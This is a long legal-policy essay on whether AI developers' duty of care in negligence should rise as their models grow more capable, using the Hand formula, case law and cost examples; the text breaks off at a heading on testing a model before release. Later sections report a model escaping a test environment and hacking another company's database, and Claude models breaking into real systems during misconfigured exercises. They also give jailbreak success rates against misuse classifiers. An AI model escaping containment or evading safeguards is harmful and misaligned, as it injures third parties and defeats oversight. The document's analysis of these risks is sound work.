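# Should an AI developer's duty of care rise as its own models become more capable?

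## The question and the law of negligence behind it

Negligence is the branch of private law that makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause to others. American courts have begun to hear their first sizeable group of negligence suits against AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models. Some lawyers and policy writers think these companies should have to take more care as their own models become more capable. They give several reasons, which American, English and EU law treat differently.

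Suppose a developer sells hospitals a program that suggests drug doses. For patients with one uncommon kidney condition, the program ignores a test result and suggests twice the safe dose. The developer also has a newer, unreleased model that could have tested the program on many thousands of invented patients over a weekend and would very probably have exposed the flaw, but nobody at the company uses it for this. A nurse follows the program's suggestion, and a patient is permanently injured. If the newer model had not existed, a court might have considered the company's testing adequate. The patient's lawyers will argue that the model's existence changes what counts as adequate testing.

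### What the patient must prove

To win a negligence claim, the patient has to establish duty, breach, causation and damage. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain other people. Breach is conduct that falls short of the care the duty requires. The breach must have caused the damage, and the damage must be of a kind that courts compensate.

The damage requirement is straightforward here. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the legal scholar Choi (2024) explains that bodily injury is the standard case, whereas courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss. However reckless the conduct, there is no negligence liability without damage. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket but isn't liable in negligence. By the same logic, a developer that doesn't use its best testing tool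 isn't liable in negligence if no damage results.

Causation is harder to prove. The patient must show that the injury would not have happened without the company's carelessness. If the company omitted a test, this means showing that the test would have found the flaw and that the company would then have fixed it in time. Developers will probably dispute both points, but the patient has an unusual advantage, because an expert could run the same model on the old version of the program to see whether it finds the flaw. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on AI harms in July 2026. According to *AI liability*, an account of the statement by the law firm A&O Shearman, the panel thinks that experiments may help claimants in English courts. Courts also refuse compensation for harm that is too remote or unforeseeable,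 a limit that American lawyers call proximate cause, but a wrong dose is a direct and foreseeable result of a flaw in a dosing program.

That leaves duty and breach, which talk of a "rising duty of care" tends to confuse. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) states that in American law a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm. The hospital's patients belong to that group however capable the developer's own models are. Greater capability may instead raise the standard of care, meaning how much care the duty requires in the circumstances, so that more conduct breaches the same duty.

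The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist, who owes the patient a duty of care whether or not software helps to read the scan. But a radiologist who fails to use an AI system that would have detected a cancer may, in some circumstances, be negligent for that reason alone. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement, expects the standard of care to change as AI tools become more capable and more widely adopted.

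The injured hospital patient faces a difficulty because nobody outside the developer can use an unreleased model. English courts compare a radiologist with competent colleagues, who may already use the tool in question. Writing about American law, Choi says courts would not expect a reasonable AI engineer to build in cutting-edge research, especially where practice has not yet absorbed it. He also says that following industry standards is no defence if the whole industry is too lax. The patient therefore has a respectable argument about breach under present law, but might not win it.

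Legislators have sometimes put the idea of a sliding standard in writing. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, contains a finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The finding states the legislature's reasons, while the operative parts of the act require safety frameworks and incident reports.

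Other proposals would widen the duty itself. In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. The customer could not recover the loss under American negligence law, because it is financial and the developer had no duty to prevent it. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release artificial agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. This would extend the duty to new kinds of loss, which is a different reform from requiring more testing to protect people the law already covers.

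### Three claims about capability

Arguments for a higher standard often conflate three claims: that a more capable model is more dangerous, that its developer knows more than others do, and that the model itself can be used to take precautions.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that general-purpose models can pose threats through their underlying capabilities, however they are used, and that this calls for expanded duties of care. There is evidence for the premise. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026, as Ramakrishnan recounts, it reported that one model could do so. Greater danger raises the expected harm in the Hand formula, the American test under which omitting a precaution is negligent when the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

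The claim about knowledge concerns what the developer could have foreseen. A developer tests its models before anyone else uses them and observes how they behave inside the company. Courts may consider a person's above-average knowledge when judging whether that person took reasonable care (the superior-knowledge rule), so a developer may not be excused for missing a risk that an outsider could not have been expected to foresee.

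The hospital case depends mostly on the claim that the model is a means of taking care. The pace of change matters here because a precaution that was impossible last year may be routine now. According to Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026, which Ramakrishnan quotes, performance on one test of software repair rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline within a year. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic delayed the model's public release because attackers could use the same skill to find vulnerabilities to exploit.

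In computer security, then, the same capability creates the danger and provides the means of care, which may be why people so readily treat the claims as one. In other areas, the claims can hold separately. A model could become much better at designing pathogens without getting any better at checking a dosing program. A developer may own a dangerous model and not know it, if it has never tested for the ability in question, or may know of a dangerous tendency and have no way to remove it. A software company that rents access to a strong model gains a new way to inspect its products without having made anything more dangerous and without special knowledge of AI.

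The differences affect what a court could reasonably require. If the concern is that a model is dangerous, the natural precautions are to add safeguards or delay its release. If the concern is what the developer knows, the developer has to act on that knowledge, perhaps by warning people. The hospital patient's complaint is that the developer could easily have used its unreleased model to find the flaw but didn't. This complaint depends on neither danger nor knowledge, since the model hurt nobody and the developer didn't know about the flaw. It would also apply to any company with access to an equally good model, whether or not that company develops AI, and to ordinary old products as much as new ones.

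### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

All of this, including the question of whether the standard of care should rise, assumes a rule based on fault. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however much care it took. American courts apply that rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that the courts are reluctant to lengthen the list. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would add catastrophic harm from frontier models by statute. Product liability starts from a defect in the thing sold and mixes strict rules with rules close to negligence. American states have not yet settled whether software is a product. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is likely to cover AI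 in England mainly where it forms part of a physical product, although the Law Commission is reviewing the point. Under a fully strict rule, the hospital patient would not need to argue about the idle model, because the developer would pay either way.

Much of the scholarship on AI liability would prefer to move away from fault-based liability. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main body of American tort law for AI models. He starts from current law, under which ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Negligence can also cover harm from a model that nobody has sold, whether thieves copied it, the developer gave it away, or staff were using it internally. In July 2026 a model escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and hacked into another company's online database. Two years earlier, Van der Merwe and colleagues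 had imagined a similar case, in which a computer worm gets out during a capability test and spreads to millions of machines. Neither case involves a sale, so product liability fits badly, whereas a negligence claim needs only a careless company and a qualifying injury.

His other main argument is that strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm its model does to strangers, even though the developer earns nothing from most of the good the model does them. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse far more often than is good for everyone else. If the developer must pay only when the decision to answer was unjustified, its interest roughly matches the public's.

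Defenders of strict liability, including Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil, reply that the developer should pay for all the harm and the government should subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy leaves the incentive to refuse unchanged, since the developer keeps the money whether or not the model answers. Only a subsidy tied to particular kinds of answer would help, and hardly any agency could administer one across everything a general-purpose model does. This seems right for ordinary abilities such as explaining doses or teaching people to code. It is less convincing for an ability with few innocent uses, such as designing new pathogens, and some writers would confine strict liability to abilities of that sort. Ramakrishnan points out that American courts have generally declined to apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to people who sell dangerous things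 rather than use them, and that negligence law would still have to cover more ordinary injuries.

He acknowledges that negligence law works imperfectly. Proving carelessness inside an AI company is expensive, so he would let a jury infer it from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot urging a child towards suicide. He also accepts that the prospect of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate the risks of their own models, and he thinks only regulation in advance can deal with that.

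### Whether developers owe strangers a duty

The hospital patient has a relatively strong claim because the developer sold the program for the use that led to the injury. The claim would be weaker if a criminal had used the developer's general-purpose model to break into the hospital's computers and the patient had been harmed as a result. The patient would never have dealt with the developer, and the criminal would be the immediate wrongdoer.

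American courts start from a general duty of care but make exceptions. Choi explains that people ordinarily have no duty to stop others from doing harm unless, for example, they have custody of the wrongdoer or have actively increased the danger. Courts also sometimes rule out a whole class of claims for policy reasons. They have held that car dealers need not check whether customers have a driving licence, though any dealer can foresee that some customers will drive badly. Some states have similarly protected gun manufacturers.

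Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, has argued that only products built for particular customer needs should give rise to liability, which would exempt the makers of general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible, both legally and as policy, to hold that developers should never be liable for misuse, but he leaves the limits of their liability open and allows that courts may need to narrow the duty in many settings. His best support is the companies' own warnings. A developer that has told the public its models might help people attack computer networks can hardly claim later that such attacks were unforeseeable. Still, foreseeability did not make the car dealers liable. Precedent does not settle whether releasing a powerful model is more like selling cars or more like leaving something dangerous unguarded, so a judge has to decide.

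OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. In another suit, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes, a woman alleges that she gave OpenAI the name of a user who was producing defamatory reports about her and asked it to step in. If she proves that, OpenAI will struggle to defend itself by saying it did not know.

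English courts are more cautious about recognising a duty of care to strangers. The Taskforce's statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, sets out existing law rather than proposing reforms. It does not bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026). Lavy, Munden and colleagues, the barristers who drafted it, expect contracts to allocate most losses between businesses, and negligence to govern much of the rest. The maker of a narrow tool, such as software for reading scans, may owe patients a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to spot and harmful. A company that has already issued updates to deal with risks is more likely to have taken on a duty. A&O Shearman finds this surprising, because it seems to penalise conscientious companies, but thinks leaving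 a known fault unfixed will usually be riskier.

The panel is more lenient towards developers of general-purpose models. It thinks they are unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Here testing means testing by someone further down the supply chain, as Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* explained about the earlier draft. The panel compares a developer whose model is misused to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers are violent but is not liable for their crimes. A developer could still be liable if the AI was obviously dangerous, or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse, but the more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be.

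Ramakrishnan and the panel write about different legal systems, but their positions are closer than they first appear. Neither would hold a developer liable for harm that nobody could foresee. The panel's passage about insufficient testing matters more, and Ramakrishnan gives a similar example, in which a university takes a copy of a model and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. Like the panel, he would not hold the original developer liable, unless it had some reason to suspect the university of carelessness. They differ more in their starting points on misuse, where the panel treats liability as rare, while Ramakrishnan starts from a general duty and asks how far to limit it. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison with knives because a misused model could do much more widespread damage, but adds that English judges dislike duties owed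 to an indeterminate class of people.

The panel is much less cautious about harm that a model causes by acting on its own. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the panel as saying it is "highly likely" that the developer, the business deploying the system, or both would be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This matters for any argument from capability, because a more capable model is commonly both more general and better able to act alone. On the panel's reasoning, generality helps protect an English developer from claims over what criminals do with its model, but autonomy exposes it to claims over what the model does by itself.

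## How capability changes the balance between risk and precaution

American appeals courts mostly explain reasonable care as weighing a risk against the burden of reducing it. More capable models can change both the risk and the burden, so this comparison provides the most direct argument for raising the standard of care as capability grows.

### The Hand formula

The best-known statement of this comparison is in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), an appeal about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. According to the opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, a row of six barges broke loose from a pier, and one drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on the barge to notice the leak because the attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

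Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L. Because tugs were constantly moving barges in a crowded wartime harbour, the court thought it fair to require an attendant on board during working hours.

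Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law, lists the same main factors without the algebra: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would eliminate or reduce the risk. Jurors rarely hear about these factors because, as Gilles (2001) observes in *On Determining Negligence*, trial judges typically tell them only to apply the standard of a reasonable person. Gilles adds that even good estimates would not decide a case. If a surgeon could have spent $1,000 on tests to avoid a 1% chance that a patient would lose the use of a leg, someone would still have to put a value on that loss.

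As Weil explains in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, P has to mean the amount by which a particular precaution reduces the probability of an accident, not the total probability, because precautions seldom remove a risk entirely. Suppose that testing the hospital's dosing program with the newer model would have cost $20,000 and removed a 2% chance of a $5 million injury. The test would have prevented $100,000 of expected harm, so omitting it was negligent by this measure, even if the developer had already spent $10 million on other tests. A developer with a small safety budget may not have been negligent, if every precaution it omitted would have cost more than the expected harm it prevented.

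### Effects of capability on risk and cost

More dangerous abilities raise the probability of harm, its severity, or both. Ramakrishnan argues that releasing a model that can carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure by itself demands more caution and a stronger justification than releasing one that can only find weaknesses in computer code, because the first will probably do more harm. Weil similarly notes that the Hand formula, if courts followed it literally, would require more precautions from a rottweiler's owner than from a poodle's.

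Courts do not always follow it literally. Weil notes that a heavy SUV is much more likely than a small car to kill a pedestrian it hits, yet the law expects roughly the same precautions from both drivers. Applied literally, it would justify reducing the probability of injury further when the possible injury is more costly. In one of Weil's hypothetical examples, each extra $100 of care cuts the remaining probability of injury by a hundredth. A possible injury of $20,000 then justifies enough care to bring the probability down to 50%, while a possible injury of $50,000 justifies enough to bring it down to 20%. The remaining expected harm is $10,000 in both cases.

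In another example, the returns on care diminish faster. An injury of about $1,300 justifies $300 of care and leaves about $650 of expected harm, while an injury of about $6,800 justifies $1,000 of care and leaves about $2,050. Both the required care and the uncompensated harm more than triple. Nobody knows which example is closer to AI safety work. If it is this one, the developer of a much more dangerous model could meet a much higher standard of care and still expose the public to more uncompensated risk than before.

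Capability can also reduce risk. A better dosing program may make fewer mistakes than its predecessor, or than a nurse working from a chart. If it does, each further test prevents less harm, which gives the developer an argument for testing less.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to judge an AI system by its results instead. An AI would be reasonable if it caused less harm than the weighted average for all the humans and AIs that do the same task. Suppose nurses calculate half of all doses and make four harmful errors per thousand, while programs calculate the other half and make two. The average is three, so a program that makes 2.5 errors per thousand is reasonable. If programs that average two errors later take over all the work, the average falls to two and the same program is no longer reasonable. The standard would therefore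 rise as the systems in use became more capable, but a testing tool that a developer had and did not use would not affect it.

A developer's own models most directly affect the burden of precautions. Testing that once took specialists months may take a model a few days. The developer still has to pay people to check the results and deal with false alarms, but the total burden may be far lower.

The burden of a precaution also includes harm to other people. Installing equipment to reduce a factory's noise or pollution, for example, may lead to layoffs or higher prices (Perry, 2024). Withholding a model also burdens others. Ramakrishnan thinks that openly releasing a model with hacking skills might sometimes help defenders more than attackers, in which case withholding it would leave the public less secure. The more useful models become, the more people lose when a developer withholds one.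 Growing capability can also make testing cheaper, so it is a stronger reason for a duty to test than for a duty to withhold.

### An example with a $200 billion loss

Ramakrishnan uses an example to show how the Hand formula works when the possible harm exceeds what the developer could pay. In the example, a developer with $5 billion in assets is working on a model that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can adopt one of three safety regimes. A basic regime costs $10 million and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. The relevant cost under the Hand formula is therefore the extra cost of moving from one regime to the next.

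| Regime | Total cost | Remaining risk | Extra cost of this step | Expected harm this step prevents | Developer's own expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | – | – | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million | $205 million |

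Every step easily passes the Hand test. A developer that stopped at the advanced regime would be negligent, because it could have prevented $800 million of expected harm by spending another $150 million.

A developer able to pay the full $200 billion would also choose the comprehensive regime under strict liability, because each step would save it more than it cost. But this developer can lose only its $5 billion. With the basic regime, its expected cost is $60 million, which is $10 million for the regime plus $50 million for the 1% chance of losing everything. Any further step would cost it more than it saved, so it chooses the basic regime.

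Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better in this situation because a developer that takes more care has some chance of persuading a jury that it was careful enough, and so keeping its assets. He concludes that the developer would have a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes.

His figures only partly support this. The comprehensive regime would cost $200 million even if it guaranteed the developer a win in court, while a developer that stops at the basic regime and is certain to lose expects to pay only $60 million. The advanced regime could be worth adopting at $50 million, but only if the developer thought it had a better than 60% chance of convincing a jury that this was enough. A court that applied the Hand formula accurately would never accept the advanced regime as enough, so a lenient court might lead this developer to take more care than an accurate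 one would.

The result also depends on how much the developer has to lose. On the same figures, an accurate negligence rule would make the comprehensive regime worthwhile for a developer with more than $30 billion to lose, while strict liability would do so only above $37.5 billion. Negligence gives the better incentive, as Ramakrishnan says, but the advantage in this example is modest.

Weil (2024) accepts in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that ordinary damages cannot deter a harm too large for the company to pay for. Weil proposes making the company pay punitive damages for that risk when its system causes a smaller harm. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. If the jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected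 harm is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and dislike awards many times larger than the compensation, so Weil's proposal would need a change in the law. The proposal also depends on near misses, and Weil acknowledges that it works badly if these warning incidents are unlikely. If only one in ten such deployments led to a successful lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay a tenth of the intended amount.

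Now suppose, varying Ramakrishnan's figures, that the developer's own model can do most of the testing and monitoring, so the comprehensive regime costs $40 million instead of $200 million. Even under strict liability, the developer's expected cost with that regime falls to $45 million, below the $60 million it would face with the basic one, so it now has a selfish reason to adopt the comprehensive regime. The result under the Hand formula doesn't change, because the regime was already worth its cost at $200 million.

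A fall in the price of a precaution changes the legal answer only if the precaution was too expensive to begin with. If the comprehensive regime had cost $1 billion, moving up to it from the advanced regime would have meant spending $950 million to prevent $800 million of expected harm, and a careful developer could have declined. Once a capable model cuts the price to $40 million, declining is negligent, even though the catastrophe is no more likely or severe than before.

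This assumes that the model does the work as well as the people and methods it replaces. If the $40 million regime left a risk of 0.6%, the advanced regime would still be worth another $10 million, because it would prevent a further $200 million of expected harm. Using its best model would not be a defence for a developer if a somewhat more expensive method was clearly better.

### Releasing a model whose risk nobody can reduce

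A model might have a dangerous tendency that no known test would reveal and no known safeguard would remove. A higher L then does not make testing more valuable, because testing would not prevent the harm. The developer's only alternative was not to release the model.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, doubts that negligence law would cover that decision. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a company used well-established safety practices rather than whether it should have built the system at all. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that where current science cannot predict or prevent a model's behaviour, "there is simply no reasonable precaution" for a court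 to point to.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, draws a similar conclusion from the July incident at OpenAI, when the company took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for a breach. Porcaro compares advanced AI to blasting, which puts bystanders at some risk however careful anyone is. Porcaro thinks advanced AI poses the same kind of risk to computer systems, and that strict liability should cover it too.

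Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The court treated taking a drug off the market as a precaution on the same scale as adding a warning to the packet. Ramakrishnan also thinks that social norms explain why courts do not question a person's decision to drive. People accept that others will sometimes drive for pleasure, but they do not similarly accept a company releasing a system with a significant risk of dangerous behaviour that the company can neither predict nor prevent.

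Ramakrishnan has found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers say they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did when the family of a teenager who killed himself sued the company. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that claimed it could not have predicted or prevented the behaviour would be inviting punitive damages.

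*Lance* supports him more on the principle than on the likely outcome. It would be hard to show that a general-purpose model is too harmful for anyone to use when most of its users do harmless work with it. The absence of that defence is also weak evidence, since any company would rather tell a jury that it was careful than that it could not control its product. The Restatement also allows courts to reject, as a matter of duty, a claim that merely making a product was negligent. Weil agrees that a court could in principle treat giving up an activity as a precaution. The two disagree mostly about what judges and juries will do, and no court has yet had to decide the question for an AI model.

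Many claimants could avoid the problem, because a developer has options between full release and no release. It can limit access to selected users or delay release, as Anthropic did with its vulnerability-finding model. A claimant can present a delay as an ordinary precaution, with a burden and an effect on harm. The delay prevents harm if software makers use the time to repair weaknesses, but if nothing improves, the same harm may come later.

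English law may offer a different answer. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a ball from a cricket ground struck a woman near her home. She lost her case because the risk was extremely small. But Lord Reid, one of the judges, said that the difficulty of precautions should not count, and that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they could not avoid creating a substantial risk. *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing* lists this kind of approach among those that could plausibly claim to be the prevailing English one.

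Under that approach, a claimant would not need to identify a precaution the developer missed. Greater capability could make a release negligent by turning a small risk into a substantial one. The claimant would still have to establish a duty of care, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers unlikely in many cases involving general-purpose models.

### Estimating probabilities without precedents

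The worked example depends on probabilities that no court will have. Porcaro objects that negligence may force judges and juries to decipher cutting-edge research in order to decide what reasonable care was. The companies also hold much of the relevant evidence, which is one reason the Future of Life Institute gives for its strict-liability bill.

But courts have always lacked good numbers. Hand himself wrote in a 1949 case, which Gilles quotes, that the statistics needed to estimate probability are never available. In *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987), Judge Richard Posner accepted that juries would for many years go on "intuiting rather than measuring" the factors in the formula.

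That case also shows that claimants can fail for lack of evidence. An intruder forced open the sliding door of a hotel guest's room and attacked her. She argued, among other things, that the hotel should have fitted a better lock, but her lawyers offered no evidence of what new locks would have cost or whether they would have worked. She lost, and Posner said that the lack of evidence left her badly placed to complain.

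A claimant who can prove that a precaution was cheap and effective needs only a rough estimate of the risk. In the $200 billion example, the extra $150 million for the comprehensive regime is worth spending if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points. Jurors would not have to decide whether the reduction was 0.4 points or 0.2, because either would be enough. If the comprehensive regime cost $40 million, it would cost $30 million more than the basic one, and a reduction of 0.015 points would justify the difference. Uncertainty about the probability therefore matters less when a model makes precautions cheaper. In the hospital case there is less uncertainty to begin with, since an expert can test the old program and count the wrong doses.

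The objection is much stronger when the precaution is expensive and the harm has never happened. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe at one in a hundred and another puts it at one in a million. Eliminating the risk is worth $2 billion on the higher estimate and $200,000 on the lower. A long delay in releasing a model might be obviously required on the first estimate and excessive on the second, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the experts.

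*Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that an AI system's own internal risk assessments could supply the estimates for the formula. Such records might be good evidence of what a developer knew, but they would be weaker evidence of the true probability, because nobody can check a model's accuracy on events that have never occurred. Weil points out that regulators also need to estimate the risk, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how a particular system failed. That helps, but negligence depends on what was foreseeable, and jurors who know that something went wrong may overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand.

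Mistakes by courts also affect how much care companies take. In another of Weil's examples, a $900 precaution would remove a 1% chance of a $100,000 injury. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $1,000 of expected harm, but a company that considers only its own costs will take it only if it is more than 90% sure that a court would hold it liable for an injury if it didn't. Weil says small errors by courts tend to make companies too careful, because a little extra care greatly improves their chance of escaping liability, while large errors tend to make them too careless.

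Large errors in estimating probability seem most likely for catastrophes without precedent, so a negligence rule may give the weakest incentives for care against the worst risks. Under strict liability, the court would not have to estimate the probability, at least when it awards ordinary damages, but the developer still would, to decide how much to spend on safety.

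## What developers can detect with their own models

A capable model reduces the burden of a precaution only if it does the work reliably and people have the resources to act on the results. The best evidence that models can do such work reliably comes from computer security, where a person can usually confirm a suspected flaw by reproducing it. There is less evidence on screening for misuse, and the results of using models to test other models are less encouraging.

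### Finding software flaws

Anthropic announced its vulnerability-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. It gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity with it within weeks. Using the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

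The most informative figures concern open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic ran the model on more than 1,000 such projects, and it flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. By late May, reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They found that 90.6% were real, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. These percentages measure how often the model's flags were right but not how many flaws it missed, which matters more to someone harmed by an undetected flaw.

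Repairs took much longer. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities, of which they had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Businesses repairing their own code moved faster, patching over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model. The maker of the hospital's dosing program would have the same advantage, since it can change its own code without waiting for volunteers.

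Finding two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, depended on more than a capable model. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab audited PHP for two months, covering only the most critical code because the budget was limited, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a PHP developer noticed signs of another problem, in how PHP handles running out of memory. Nobody could show how an attacker might exploit it, and the security team could not agree on a fix. In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the foundation admits to "a structural failure".

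Earlier in 2026 the foundation had also helped to scan PHP with Claude Mythos, but it says that only reports from August onwards made the full danger clear. The security firm Calif began its own audit on 30 July. On 11 August it reported a way for a stranger to run code on a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI funded Calif's audit and that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a generally available model. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the flaws separately with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

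In *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, Calif's researchers say they had not expected to find anything critical, since so many others had already audited PHP with AI. They succeeded after asking questions based on a related flaw that their colleague Stefan Esser had found in 2004. Calif thinks knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. If that is right, a court should not assume that anyone with the same model would have found the same flaw.

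The repair took another ten weeks. Pearlman (2026), in an essay also titled *PHP2Shell*, says it changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. A month later PHP patched seven more critical vulnerabilities. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of them came from an incomplete fix in the October release.

Checking reports also takes a lot of work. Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, did not describe a vulnerability or did not reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. The team uses AI to sort and check reports, but a person decides every case.

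Models can still save a great deal of skilled labour in the search for bugs. The security firm Trail of Bits used one to build a set of automated tests for zlib, a data-compression library, in a day. The same work once took skilled researchers weeks, according to the firm's *From the maintainers*. But experts were still needed for the work that followed the search when the firm joined OpenAI in a wider effort to repair open-source software. Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers for this effort, according to its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). In the first week they found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes.

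### Screening for misuse

A misuse classifier is a program, often itself an AI model, that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) tested such a system at Anthropic, mainly against attempts to get help with chemical weapons. Of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past the model's safeguards, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

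In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced both the added computing and the refusals. Their system runs a lightweight check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing. It added about 1% to the computing and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. This refusal rate is close to a false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags, though some of the refused requests may have been harmful. The newer system would wrongly refuse at most about 500 requests in a million, compared with 3,800 for the older one.

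Those rates may not carry over to other subjects. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, but attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions about software flaws. Anthropic lets vetted security professionals use its models without certain safeguards, which suggests its classifiers would otherwise interfere with legitimate work.

Classifiers can also screen what a model does. In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models were supposed to attack a simulated target, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. They ran without the usual misuse safeguards, as is standard in such exercises.

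Anthropic then checked whether its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and those on its coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious incident. Three incidents are far too few to estimate how often the classifiers miss something. A proper estimate would also have to include the harmless runs the classifiers would have stopped.

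Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company has since added to its own tests. If a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Testing a model before release

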